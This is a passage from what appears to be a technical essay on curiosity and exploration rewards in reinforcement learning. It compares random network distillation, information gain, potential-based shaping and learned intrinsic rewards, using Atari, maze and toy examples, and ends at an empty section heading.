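*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses a different prediction problem. It trains a neural network f̂ to reproduce the output of another network, f, whose parameters are random and fixed. The reward is the squared difference between the two outputs for the agent's current observation s′, ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖². The output of f is meaningless, but f̂ gets better at reproducing it for the kinds of image it has trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar image.

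*Learning progress* rewards improvement in prediction. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 1991, shortly after proposing a reward for unpredictability. *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids* describes the change as a correction to the earlier design. In the version that Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, set out, the agent compares its model p with the model p⁺ that it has after learning from the new observation:

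r_curiosity = log p⁺(s′ | s, a) − log p(s′ | s, a)

*Information gain* measures how far an observation moves the agent's belief state, its probabilities over the ways θ that the world might be. If an observation changes the belief state from b to b′, the agent earns

r_curiosity = Σθ b′(θ) log [ b′(θ) / b(θ) ]

On average, this equals the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about θ. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

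Information gain differs from the value of information. For the robot choosing between two closets, the sign that was worth 0.3 batteries carries 0.88 bits, and the note that was worth nothing still carries 0.08 bits. The gap can be enormous in a large world. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) calls this "the curse of curiosity." Identifying an environment completely may take more facts than an agent can collect, or even infinitely many, so an agent that values all facts equally can spend its whole life on irrelevant ones.

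### Active inference

Active inference also values information for its own sake. According to Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Curiosity*, the theory comes from computational neuroscience and tells an agent to choose the action with the lowest *expected free energy*:

G(a) = −E[information gain | a] − E[log p_pref(o) | a]

Here o is what the agent will observe, and p_pref is a distribution that assigns high probability to the outcomes the agent prefers. An action can therefore score well because it is expected to lead to a preferred outcome or to be informative. An active-inference agent would read the note about the closets if reading it carried no penalty.

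Li and colleagues adapt this into a rule for choosing experiments. The agent picks the action that maximizes

β I(θ; o | a) − E[h(o) | a]

where I(θ; o | a) is the expected information gain about θ, h(o) measures how far the outcome falls short of the goal, and β sets how much shortfall the agent will accept for a bit of information. They restrict θ to something that matters for the task. A robot that maps a chemical leak so that someone can decide where to send a response team, for example, should care only about features of the leak that affect that decision.

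In one set of tests, their method cut the risk of a bad decision by up to 39% compared with greedy sampling. In another, it found an average of 9.75 previously unseen families of active drug molecules, compared with 2 for greedy search. Greedy methods choose whatever looks best now, so these results show that some allowance for learning helps. A value-of-information calculation would also provide that allowance. The restriction on θ brings the information term closer to such a calculation, but the term is still measured in bits, so somebody has to choose β, the exchange rate between information and reward. In Bayes-adaptive planning, that rate follows from the task.

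### Montezuma's Revenge

Byrnes cites research on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as evidence that curiosity rewards are essential. These results did much to popularize such rewards, but they are now of historical interest because researchers solved the game years ago.

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground pyramid full of traps, and the first level has 24 rooms. To earn any points, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder to reach a key (*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). A well-known agent from 2015 that explored by the ε-greedy rule scored 0 after 200 million frames of play. Bellemare and colleagues added a pseudo-count bonus in 2016, and within 50 million frames their agent consistently got through 15 rooms. One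 of its runs reached 6,600 points.

Burda and colleagues then compared three agents on six games in which rewards are rare. One had no curiosity reward, one earned a reward for errors in predicting what would happen next, and one used random network distillation:

| Game | No curiosity reward | Prediction error | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
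| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

Random network distillation made a large difference in the first three games and little or none in the others. Agents that earned only the curiosity reward, without the game's points, consistently found more than half of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, and one run found 21. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* suggests that such successes may not carry over to the world outside games, because designers arrange games so that seeking novelty leads players through them. In the paper's tests of agents trained on curiosity alone in 48 Atari games, one version beat random play in 75% of them, but in some games a curious agent did worse than random.

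The contrast between 0 and 8,152 also exaggerates the effect of curiosity. By 2018, better learning algorithms let agents reliably score about 2,500 without any special exploration method. Burda and colleagues point out that even a random player picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several bonuses on the same, more modern agent, and each scored better than its inventors had reported. The pseudo-count from 2016 reached 5,000 points and matched the newer bonuses, while ε-greedy exploration still did poorly.

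The methods that eventually succeeded at Montezuma's Revenge didn't need a curiosity reward. When *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Stanley and Clune, 2018) announced one of them, the previous best average score was 11,347. Go-Explore returns to a place it has already reached and explores from there. Its developers contrast this with simply rewarding the agent for discovering new areas in NVIDIA's *Retracing AI's Steps, Go-Explore Algorithms Solve Trickiest Atari Games*. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that Go-Explore's scores became so high that the game's counter rolled over. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* describes another approach, which starts each practice game from a point in a recorded human game and so largely removes the need to explore.

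These results confirm that random exploration is a poor way to find rare rewards, but not that the remedy has to be in the reward function. Go-Explore builds the search for new places into the algorithm itself, and OpenAI used a human player's knowledge. The agents in these comparisons also don't account for their own uncertainty when they plan, so the results are little evidence against the ideal planner described in the previous section.

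Burda and colleagues report a failure that seems to support planning. The final room of the first level is behind two locked doors. The level has six doors but only four keys, each of which works once, so to reach that room the player has to leave two of the easier doors shut and give up the immediate reward for opening them. The curious agent almost never did so, because its novelty reward was too small to make up for the lost points. Burda and colleagues conclude that their bonus is enough for local choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not for exploration that requires coordinated decisions over a long time.

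### Six curiosity rewards compared

Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, ran a more systematic comparison, and their agents do plan with a model. Each agent starts with no knowledge of its environment, estimates where its actions lead, and chooses actions by the curiosity reward it expects to collect. The study compares six rewards:

- novelty, which is higher for situations the agent has seldom visited;
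- surprise, which is the prediction error defined above;
- information gain;
- empowerment, which favors situations where the agent's actions have many different, predictable results;
- the maximum occupancy principle, which combines surprise with a reward for varied actions;
- successor-predecessor exploration, which favors rare situations and those that lead to isolated regions.

The researchers generated mazes with 100 locations and added special rooms to some of the mazes. A "sink" room is easy to end up in from other locations, a "source" room has exits to many distant places, and a "stochastic" room makes the results of actions partly random. They measured how quickly each agent found every location, how accurate its model became, and how evenly it spread its visits.

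Across 135 types of maze, information gain did best on finding locations and on accuracy, while novelty did best on visiting locations evenly. Layout also mattered a lot. Novelty was among the best rewards for finding locations when they formed a single line, but among the worst when the maze branched at every point. A novelty-seeking agent goes back to places it has rarely visited and may never try some of the exits it passes. Agents seeking empowerment did poorly everywhere because they expected to have little control in unexplored regions. An equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best score on all three measures in every type of maze.

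Gruaz and colleagues then hid task rewards in the mazes. Agents that sought information gain were quickest to find a reward that was present from the start. They were also quickest when the reward appeared after 2,000 steps and the researchers told them where it was. The second result is probably the study's best argument for curiosity, because the agents had to learn before they had a task. An ideal planner would have done so only if its prior gave enough weight to a task appearing later.

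Gruaz and colleagues compared agents with different curiosity rewards, but the only agent without one acted at random. None of the agents planned for task reward while taking account of what they would learn, so the study shows which curiosity rewards work best but doesn't show that a planner needs one. All the agents also had perfect memory and efficient planning, and the study leaves open how the ranking would change for agents with more limited memory or planning.

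Erik Peterson and Timothy Verstynen make a much stronger claim, that exploration for the sake of reward is never needed. They argue that an agent should explore only to learn, treat collecting reward as a separate objective, and at each moment pursue whichever is worth more. The results on hidden rewards give this some support, since agents that cared only about learning found rewards efficiently. But the agent still has to compare the worth of learning with the worth of reward. In the choice between a safe and an unknown option, trying the unknown one was a mistake with three steps left and correct with four. The agent would have learned exactly as much from the first try in both cases, so a measure of learning alone can't distinguish them. If the agent corrects for the number of steps left and for what it could do with the knowledge, it is calculating the value of information.

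### The noisy television

The best-known objection to curiosity rewards is a thought experiment about a television. Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that the light in a closet is permanently on or permanently off. Opening the door gives the robot one bit of surprise and one bit of information, and opening it again gives neither. Next to the closet, a television shows the result of a new coin toss every second. The robot knows the coin is fair, so each toss gives it one bit of surprise and no information. If the robot is rewarded for surprise, it may keep watching the television forever.

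Elmoznino and colleagues prove the general relationship:

E[surprise] = E[information gain] + H(s′ | s, a, θ)

The last term is the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew exactly how the world works, so it never shrinks. In a world without randomness, this term is zero, so surprise and information gain are the same on average. This helps explain why rewards for prediction error often work well in video games.

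*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* put a television in its nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Agents learned drastically more slowly, though with enough training they sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. The same problem explains the prediction-error agent's score of 400 in Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers had set the game to repeat the player's previous action at random moments, so an agent standing near a doorway couldn't tell which room it would be in next. The agent kept moving back and forth between two rooms and scored much lower than the agent with no curiosity reward.

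One remedy is to ignore anything the agent's actions can't affect, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that this fails if the agent has a remote control. Another, random network distillation, avoids the original problem because the same image always has the same correct answer. It still has trouble with a screen of white noise, where practically every image is new. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), an agent using this method earned its highest curiosity rewards from such a screen. Of the curiosity methods in that test, only the paper's own modified version outperformed an agent without a curiosity reward.

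Counting seems to cope better with randomness. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that various bonuses performed about equally well in the standard version of Montezuma's Revenge, but its count-based bonus did better than random network distillation in a more random version. Rewarding learning progress should, in principle, keep an agent from getting stuck on the television, because the agent can't get better at predicting a fair coin. Measuring learning progress used to take a lot of computation. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) presents a version with which an agent makes meaningful progress in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation.

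Elmoznino and colleagues proved that no reward built from a finite number of the probabilities a trained sequence model assigns to observations can match information gain on average in every environment. They found a good approximation for simpler problems, where one experiment doesn't change the conditions for the next. A moving robot doesn't meet that condition, because what it sees after turning left depends on where its earlier moves took it.

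### The alarm and the display

The television distracts an agent from exploring. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves that, for several standard curiosity rewards, an agent that fully maximizes its reward still doesn't explore well.

The main example is a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. When the agent switches the machine on, it permanently chooses one of two modes. *Inspection* reveals right away whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display dark. *Play* doesn't reveal this, but keeps the display running and responds to button presses with digits and randomly chosen colors. The agent already knows the rule that produces the digits and colors, so it has nothing to learn from them. It can hear the alarm in both modes.

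Viteri and colleagues count one choice as strictly better exploration than another if an agent that made the first could write a convincing record of the second, but not vice versa. An agent that chose inspection could write a convincing record of the play mode by making up digits and colors by the known rule and copying in what it heard from the alarm. An agent that chose play can't do the reverse. Even if the alarm has been silent for a million steps, it may still ring later, so the agent would have to guess what inspection would have revealed. Inspection is therefore strictly better by this standard.

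Agents that maximize the following rewards all skip it:

- A pseudo-count bonus, if the agent plans for at least 64 steps, because the display shows a greater variety of symbols than the inspection mode does.
- A reward for surprise, however much or little the agent discounts the future, because the random colors remain unpredictable.
- Empowerment, because the buttons control something only while the display is running.

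In separate small examples, agents that maximize other popular rewards also miss available information. An agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle takes the informative action only a third of the time.

Information gain does better. With any discounting, an agent that maximizes it chooses inspection, which yields one bit immediately. Without discounting, the agent has no preference, because both modes yield two bits in total. Listening reaches that total because the longer the alarm stays silent, the more confident the agent becomes that it will never ring.

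The indifference depends on there being infinitely many possible alarm times. In their main positive result, Viteri and colleagues prove that when the agent's prior gives probability to only finitely many ways the world might be, a policy that explores strictly better always has a higher total information gain, without discounting. The same is true of a reward based on squared changes in the agent's probabilities. These totals depend on how much the agent can expect to know in the end, not on the steps by which it learns. Two other measures of how far beliefs move don't have this property. Agents that maximize them prefer learning three facts one at a time to learning the same three and a fourth all at once, because several small changes of belief add up to more than one large one.

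Both the failures and the guarantee apply to agents that maximize their rewards perfectly. An agent in training is far from doing that, and a flawed curiosity reward may still get it out of its first room, as happened in the maze. So the alarm example doesn't refute the bootstrapping argument, but it does make choosing a reward harder. The reward with the guarantee is defined over an explicit set of possible worlds and the agent's probabilities for each, so an agent that can compute it already has the belief state that Bayes-adaptive planning requires. Byrnes's newborn learner has no such belief state and would have to start with one of the cruder rewards.

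## Curiosity as a correction for limited planners

An agent that could calculate the value of information exactly would already know what is worth exploring. Real agents can't, because the number of possible belief states grows exponentially with the planning horizon. Their designers can try to improve the planning, or they can change the reward so that an agent that plans badly still does roughly what a better planner would have done. On this view, a curiosity reward makes up for limited planning, and how much of it an agent needs depends on how limited its planning is.

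### The optimal reward problem

Designers usually reward an agent for exactly the outcome they want. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, first suggested treating the choice of reward as a separate problem, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, worked it out more fully. The designer has a score F for the agent's whole history h, such as the number of batteries a robot finds in its lifetime. The designer then looks for the reward function under which this particular agent gets the best score:

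r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h) | A, r, P]

Here A is the agent, including its learning algorithm and its defects, and P is the range of environments it may face. The expression is the average score when A learns from reward r in environments drawn from P. The designer can always use the score itself as the reward, so r* does at least as well as that choice, and whether it does better depends on A.

Suppose A is unbounded, so that after any history it takes the action with the highest expected score. No other way of acting has a higher expected score, so a different reward can't improve A's behavior and may make it worse. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) presents this as a conjecture, but it follows almost directly from the paper's definition of an unbounded agent.

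A bounded agent falls short of the best behavior for any reward it is given, but its mistakes may do less harm under a different reward. Designers should therefore judge a reward by the behavior the agent actually reaches. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) concludes that designers should consider even rewards that change which behavior is optimal.

### The bird and the worm

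Singh and colleagues tested this on a simulated bird in a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see a worm only when standing on it.

The bird learns a model from experience and can plan any distance ahead with it. But the model uses only what the bird senses at the moment, so it has no record of which corridors the bird has just found empty. The bird is also a certainty-equivalent planner, meaning it plans as if its current model were correct, so it never anticipates its own learning.

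The researchers searched over rewards of the form

r = β₁ (1 if the bird has just eaten) + β₂ (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took this action in this place. They then counted worms over a lifetime of 10,000 steps:

| Reward | β₁ | β₂ | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the bird acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

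The bird rewarded only for eating worms ate about one in its whole life, far fewer than a bird moving at random. Its model kept predicting food where it had found food before, and the bird got stuck. Under the best reward, an action that the bird last took ten steps ago earns 0.89, six times as much as a worm. That reward made the bird search the corridors systematically, and it ate worms as it came across them.

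The term for c is a curiosity reward that never runs out. A bonus based on visit counts would shrink as the bird got to know the grid, and the bird would get stuck again. Because the worm keeps moving, this bird has to explore for as long as it lives.

Sorg and colleagues ran the same test for 200,000 steps and added a planner that tracks where the worm could be and allows for how its beliefs will change. The bird with the best reward averaged 745 worms per 10,000 steps, and the belief-tracking planner averaged 1,153. The reward therefore brought the bird to about 65% of the planner's result without any improvement to the bird's model. This is probably the clearest single result for the view that curiosity corrects for a planner's limitations, though it was less effective than better planning.

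The best correction can also be the opposite of curiosity. In another of their environments, the middle of the grid is a dark room covering two locations that the bird can't tell apart. A bird rewarded only for eating kept entering the room and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out on the other, and ate 0.014 worms per step. The best reward included a large penalty for being where the bird's model was often wrong and a small bonus for actions it had seldom tried. With this reward, the bird took the long way around the room and ate 0.090 worms per step, very close to the best possible for a bird that avoids the room. A reward for prediction error would have drawn the bird into the room.

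These rewards came from trying out many candidates in simulation, which a designer can't always do. But they did carry over a little. Sorg and colleagues moved the dark-room reward to an environment with a giant fan that the bird had trouble modeling. With that reward, the bird got 0.078 worms per step, compared with 0.081 with the reward they had tuned for the fan and 0.034 with a reward only for eating.

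### A bonus with a guarantee

None of these experiments says how large a bonus should be in an environment nobody has simulated. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, give a formula that comes with a proof. Their agent plans with

V(s, b) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + β / (1 + n(s, a)) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b) ]

where n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in situation s, including any imaginary trials that its prior stands for. Bayes-adaptive planning would have V(s′, b′) at the end, but here the beliefs stay at b. The agent plans as if it will never learn anything, which makes the equation easy to solve, and the bonus stands in for the learning that the plan leaves out.

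The substitution works because one more observation changes the agent's predictions by only a limited amount. If the agent has already seen an action's results n times, another result shifts its predicted probabilities by at most 2/(1 + n) in total. The extra reward an ideal planner could get by updating its beliefs is therefore limited too, and Kolter and Ng prove that a bonus with β = 2H², where H is the horizon, always covers it. So the agent never undervalues a situation compared with the ideal planner. It may overvalue one, but that leads the agent to go there, which raises n and shrinks the bonus.

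With high probability, the agent's plans are within a chosen margin ε of the ideal Bayesian planner's on all but a limited number of steps. That number grows in proportion to

|S| |A| H⁶ / ε²

apart from a logarithmic factor, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of situations and actions. This is a great improvement on exponential growth, but doubling the horizon still multiplies the limit by 64.

The guarantee is only that the agent will match the ideal planner, not that it will discover the truth. Kolter and Ng's bonus shrinks much faster than the usual β/√N, falling to about a hundredth of its first value by the hundredth visit. They prove that for any bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√N, there are environments where the agent has at least a 15% chance of staying with the worse of two options forever. Ideal Bayesian planners can get stuck in the same way, as in the safe-or-unknown example.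 An agent that must find the best option in every possible environment needs to explore more than an ideal planner would.

The proof also requires a much larger bonus than is useful. In a test with five situations and a horizon of 6, it requires β = 72, while the best value Kolter and Ng found was about 2.5. BAMCP, the sampling-based planner, also easily beat this bonus method in the maze with three flags. The guarantee shows that a simple bonus can replace planning over beliefs in principle, but not that it can do so efficiently.

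### Which corrections leave the best behavior unchanged

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extend this idea from one bonus to curiosity rewards in general. (A BAMDP is the problem that Bayes-adaptive planning solves.) They divide the value of the agent's position into two parts:

V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀)

Here h is everything the agent has observed and h₀ is what it knew at the start. The part in brackets is the value of the information the agent has gathered. The last term, called the value of opportunity, is what situation s would be worth if the agent had learned nothing.

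Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed worth 21 per step. A nearby bush has a 10% chance of being worth 150 per step and is otherwise worth nothing. Each crossing between the plants subtracts 5, and each later reward counts 95% as much as the one before. Eating the weed forever is worth 420. An ideal planner would check the bush and come back if it found no food, which is worth 600 on average.

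A certainty-equivalent caterpillar compares only fixed plans. It calculates that moving to the bush and staying there is worth 280, so it never leaves the weed. This calculation omits the 320 it would gain from being able to return to the weed after finding the bush empty. According to Lidayan and colleagues, many standard learning algorithms make the same omission, and curiosity rewards are popular because they compensate for it. On this account, a curiosity reward fails when it doesn't track the value of the information, as happens with the noisy television.

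A correction should also do no harm to an agent that doesn't need it. Lidayan and colleagues prove exactly which rewards have this property. The designer assigns a number φ, called a *potential*, to each possible history, for example the number of rooms the agent has seen so far. The agent then earns the change in that number:

r_curiosity = γ φ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

When the agent adds up these bonuses over its lifetime, with later ones discounted, each φ after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus. These cancel, leaving only the starting value, which is the same whatever the agent does. So the behavior that earns the most reward is the same with or without the bonus. There is also a proof that any bonus without this form changes the best behavior in at least one environment.

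This result covers agents that plan over their whole learning process, and training methods that search for such agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead looks for a fixed way of behaving that does well in each episode. There the potential must also never decrease and must have an upper limit, so the bonus eventually dies out. In one test, the agent faced 100 levers, only one of which gave any reward, and the potential φ was the number of different levers it had tried. The agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus, then settled on the right one. When the bonus instead rewarded varying its recent choices, the agent kept leaving the right lever to collect it.

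The same method can deal with the television. Prediction error goes up every time the agent turns back to the screen, so it can't serve as φ in ordinary learning. Lidayan and colleagues replace part of it with the best accuracy the agent's model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples, which watching random pictures can't keep raising. They handle the attraction of unfamiliar places with a separate potential that depends only on where the agent is. In a small version of the problem, an agent with the ordinary curiosity reward settled in front of the television and earned almost no task reward, while an agent with the converted reward learned to reach the goal sooner than one with no bonus. *Minding Motivation* (2025) describes such side effects as an active research topic.

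Lidayan and colleagues also found a case like the dark room, where the agent needed less curiosity. They trained agents to choose between two options for ten turns, where one option paid off 90% of the time and the other 10%. Early in training, the agents switched between the options too much. A potential based on how often an agent had chosen whichever option paid off first helped the agents learn the best strategy sooner. When they used the same count directly as a reward, the agents learned to stick with that option even when it was the worse one and had paid off by luck.

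### The safe and the unknown option with a bonus

A planner that looks only one step ahead never tries an option with an unknown payoff if that option at first looks 0.1 worse than a safe payoff of 0.6. The designer can correct this by adding a bonus of more than 0.1 for the first use. If the first try succeeds, the planner keeps choosing the option without any bonus, and if it fails, the planner goes back to the safe one.

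The ideal bonus would equal what the one-step planner leaves out, which is the extra reward it can expect on the remaining steps because of what it learns from the first try. With four steps, three remain after the first try. An ideal planner would earn an average of 1.933 on those three steps if it has made the first try and 1.8 if it hasn't, so the information is worth 0.133. The same calculation for shorter horizons gives the second column below, and the other columns give expected total task reward.

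| Steps | Value of the first try's information | One-step planner, no bonus | One-step planner, bonus above 0.1 | Ideal planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.033 | 1.200 | 1.133 | 1.200 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 1.800 | 1.783 | 1.800 |
| 4 | 0.133 | 2.400 | 2.433 | 2.433 |

With four steps left, the bonus makes the one-step planner perform exactly as well as the ideal planner. The same bonus is a mistake at every shorter horizon, and the loss is largest, at 0.1, when only one step is left and the information is useless.

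A fixed bonus for trying an option the first time can also be too weak. After one failure, there is still a 16% chance that the unknown option succeeds more than 60% of the time. With a thousand steps left, an ideal planner would try it again, but the one-step planner never does because it has already received the bonus.

Turning the bonus into a potential removes the worst mistake. Let φ be 0.2 once the agent has tried the unknown option and 0 before that. Lidayan and colleagues set φ to zero after the last step of their ten-turn task, since information has no value once no choices remain, and the same rule applies here. A first try on the last step therefore earns no bonus, so the one-step planner chooses the safe option. With two or three steps left, it still tries the unknown option when it shouldn't, because it counts the 0.2 bonus but not the 0.2 that will be subtracted at the end.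 An ideal planner counts both, and they cancel out.

The one-step planner would choose correctly at every horizon if φ were the total reward that an ideal planner could still expect, given what the agent has seen. The bonus for trying the unknown option, relative to playing safe, would then match the second column of the table. But calculating this φ requires solving the planning problem that the bonus was supposed to avoid. In practice designers have to approximate it, and each approximation will be wrong at some horizons.

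### Searching for curiosity rewards

If a good correction is hard to derive, a computer can search for one. Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning Curiosity Algorithms*, searched through short programs that calculate a curiosity reward from what the agent sees and does. They tested half of the roughly 52,000 candidates on agents moving around a simulated room. The best program uses five operations. It trains a network to guess the agent's action from what the agent sees, and rewards the agent when the guess changes a lot from one moment to the next. Thirteen of the top 16 programs were variants of it, and the researchers knew of no earlier proposal like it.

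They also searched for a rule to combine the curiosity reward i with the task reward r. The winner among 2,500 candidates, when i is small, comes to roughly

i² + (1 − t/T) i + (t/T) r

where t is the agent's age and T is the length of its life. The agent starts out almost purely curious and ends up caring almost only about the task. This is the schedule Byrnes recommends, and here it came out of a search that scored agents on a task.

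The top programs then did well on quite different problems. On a simulated four-legged walker, agents using them averaged between 67.5 and 80.0, about the same as agents with published curiosity rewards, while agents whose extra reward was constant or random noise averaged between −95.3 and −39.9. This shows that curiosity can help a standard learning algorithm, but not that a search for high task reward alone would have produced curiosity, because Alet and colleagues selected for exploration in the first stage by scoring programs on how many different places the agent visited.

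*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) avoids that problem by judging a learned reward on the total task reward an agent collects over its lifetime. The agent starts each lifetime with random parameters, so anything carried over from one lifetime to the next has to be in the reward function. The learned rewards still worked when the researchers changed how the environment behaved or used a different kind of learning agent. A reward defines the agent's goal, and the agent works out how to reach it, so an agent with a learned reward should adapt to such changes better than one with a fixed set of habits.

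Natural selection does something similar. Genes can affect what an animal finds rewarding, but they can't specify where food will be. Singh and colleagues imitated this with an agent that lived for 20,000 steps in a grid with two boxes. The boxes held no food for the first half of its life, and after that every closed box did. Out of 54,000 reward functions, the best one made a hungry agent prefer opening a box to doing anything else, even while there was no food. The agent therefore practiced opening boxes early in life and already knew how when food appeared.

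Alet and colleagues suggest that evolution produced curiosity to get animals to explore early in life. The simulations show only that selection can produce such a reward. If evolution did produce curiosity this way, that would be evidence that it benefits animals with short lives and limited foresight, but it wouldn't follow that an agent without those limits needs it. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an animal with a perfect understanding of the world would do best if it cared only about its number of descendants. By that standard even hunger is a correction, since selection favors eating only because it tends to lead to offspring. Singh and colleagues conclude that curiosity and hunger differ only in how directly they lead to offspring.

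### What happens as planners improve

Sorg and colleagues varied how far ahead their bird could plan, in a version of the grid where it could always see the worm. The bird never needed to look more than eight steps ahead to reach a worm. A bird that could plan that far gained nothing from the extra reward, and neither did a bird that didn't plan at all. The reward helped birds that planned fewer steps a great deal, in some cases as much as letting them plan two steps further.

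Planning further ahead isn't always the improvement an agent needs, though. The bird that ate one worm in 10,000 steps could already plan without limit, but it needed a memory of where it had looked and a model of what it didn't know. Even a very powerful planner can need a correction if it treats its best guess as the truth.

When the correction is a potential, its influence fades as the horizon grows, so the designer never has to decide when to remove it. Lidayan and colleagues show that, for a planner that looks k steps ahead, a potential no larger than φ_max has no effect once 2γᵏφ_max is smaller than the smallest difference in total reward that the planner can detect. If φ_max is 1, γ is 0.95 and the planner ignores differences below 0.01, this happens at 104 steps.

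An ordinary curiosity bonus may become more harmful as the agent improves. A weak learner might wander away from the noisy television by accident, but a strong one will work out that staying there yields the most reward. Designers who use such a bonus eventually have to reduce it, and the safe-or-unknown example suggests that when to do so depends on how much the agent could still use what it might learn.

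Exact planning over beliefs will remain infeasible in most realistic environments, so even very capable agents will probably need some help in valuing information. That help can come from the planner's estimates instead of a curiosity reward. Along any plan of k steps, the rewards from a potential φ cancel except at the two ends, so only the value of φ at the planning horizon affects the planner's choice. The designer could get the same effect without changing the reward by having the planner add an estimate of what its knowledge will be worth beyond the horizon. BAMCP's exploration bonus is likewise used only within its search. The case for correcting bounded agents is strong, but it supports a curiosity reward only where changing the reward is easier than improving the planner's estimates.

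## Exploration learned from ordinary reward

Training can teach an agent to value information even if nobody writes a curiosity reward or gives the agent a formula for the value of information. If an agent earns more task reward when it explores, training that reinforces whatever earns task reward may teach it to explore, much as it teaches a chess program to protect its queen.

### Branwen's case

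In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that curiosity is a capability like any other, which a neural network will learn if it raises reward and not otherwise. Memory works the same way. It is useless when the environment changes too quickly, and also when the environment changes so slowly that the network can build the best behavior into its parameters.

According to Branwen, curiosity is useful only under certain conditions. The environment has to contain things the agent couldn't have known in advance, but it also has to be predictable enough for knowledge to have some value. The agent has to remember what it finds, be able to act on it, and live long enough to gain back what it gave up to find it. Branwen thinks this is why plants are never curious and young animals are more curious than old ones.

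Artificial agents often face different conditions from animals. Branwen's main example is play. A kitten has to practice pouncing because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it, and the cat genome can't store everything an adult has learned. The makers of a robot cat could copy a trained network into each new body. The network would still have to adjust to small differences between bodies, but this could take only seconds or minutes if they had trained it in simulations where the body was slightly different each time.

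Branwen describes several ways for such robots to gain knowledge without being curious. They could learn from recordings of people, who explore a great deal and often film the results. They could also explore in simulation. A large fleet would run into many unusual situations just by working, and even ε-greedy exploration can be enough when every robot learns from the others' experience. If that failed, designers could give each robot a different theory of the world to act on, like the fleet described in the comment under Soares's essay.

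These are viable alternatives to a curiosity reward, especially for a company with a large fleet and good simulations. But some still depend on curiosity or deliberate exploration. A network that learns from recordings of people benefits from those people's curiosity, and designers who assign different theories across the fleet are planning its exploration themselves.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a network will learn to explore whenever exploring would increase its reward. Early in training, the network may not try exploring, or may be too unskilled to benefit from what it finds.

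### How training can replace planning over beliefs

In meta-reinforcement learning, the network's parameters stay fixed within a task, and it adapts only through its memory of what it has done and seen. Across tasks, training adjusts the parameters to raise the average total reward:

J(π) = E_θ [ E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T | π, θ ] ]

Here θ is a task drawn from the training distribution, T is the last step, and π is the network's rule for choosing an action given its history. A Bayes-adaptive planner whose prior is the training distribution maximizes the same quantity. The planner's belief state summarizes its history, so a network that remembers the whole history has all the information the planner uses. The best possible network would therefore do as well as the ideal planner, without having to represent probabilities or apply Bayes' rule explicitly.

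Suppose a designer trains a network on thousands of versions of the earlier game, in which the agent chooses at each of four steps between a safe option worth 0.6 and an unknown one. Each version draws a new payoff probability for the unknown option. Trying the unknown option first and making the best use of the result still earns 2.433 on average, against 2.4 for always playing safe, so training for total reward should favor trying the unknown option first.

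But a network early in training doesn't make the best use of the result. If it tries the unknown option and then chooses at random on the other three steps, it earns only 0.5 + 3 × 0.55 = 2.15. Suppose instead that after the first try it plays like the ideal planner with probability q, and at random otherwise. It then earns 2.15 + 0.283q, which exceeds 2.4 only if q is above 88%. Until the network is that reliable, training for total reward will discourage it from trying the unknown option, so it may never get the practice it needs to become reliable. Over a thousand steps, the required reliability drops to roughly 40%.

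### Rentschler and Roberts's experiment

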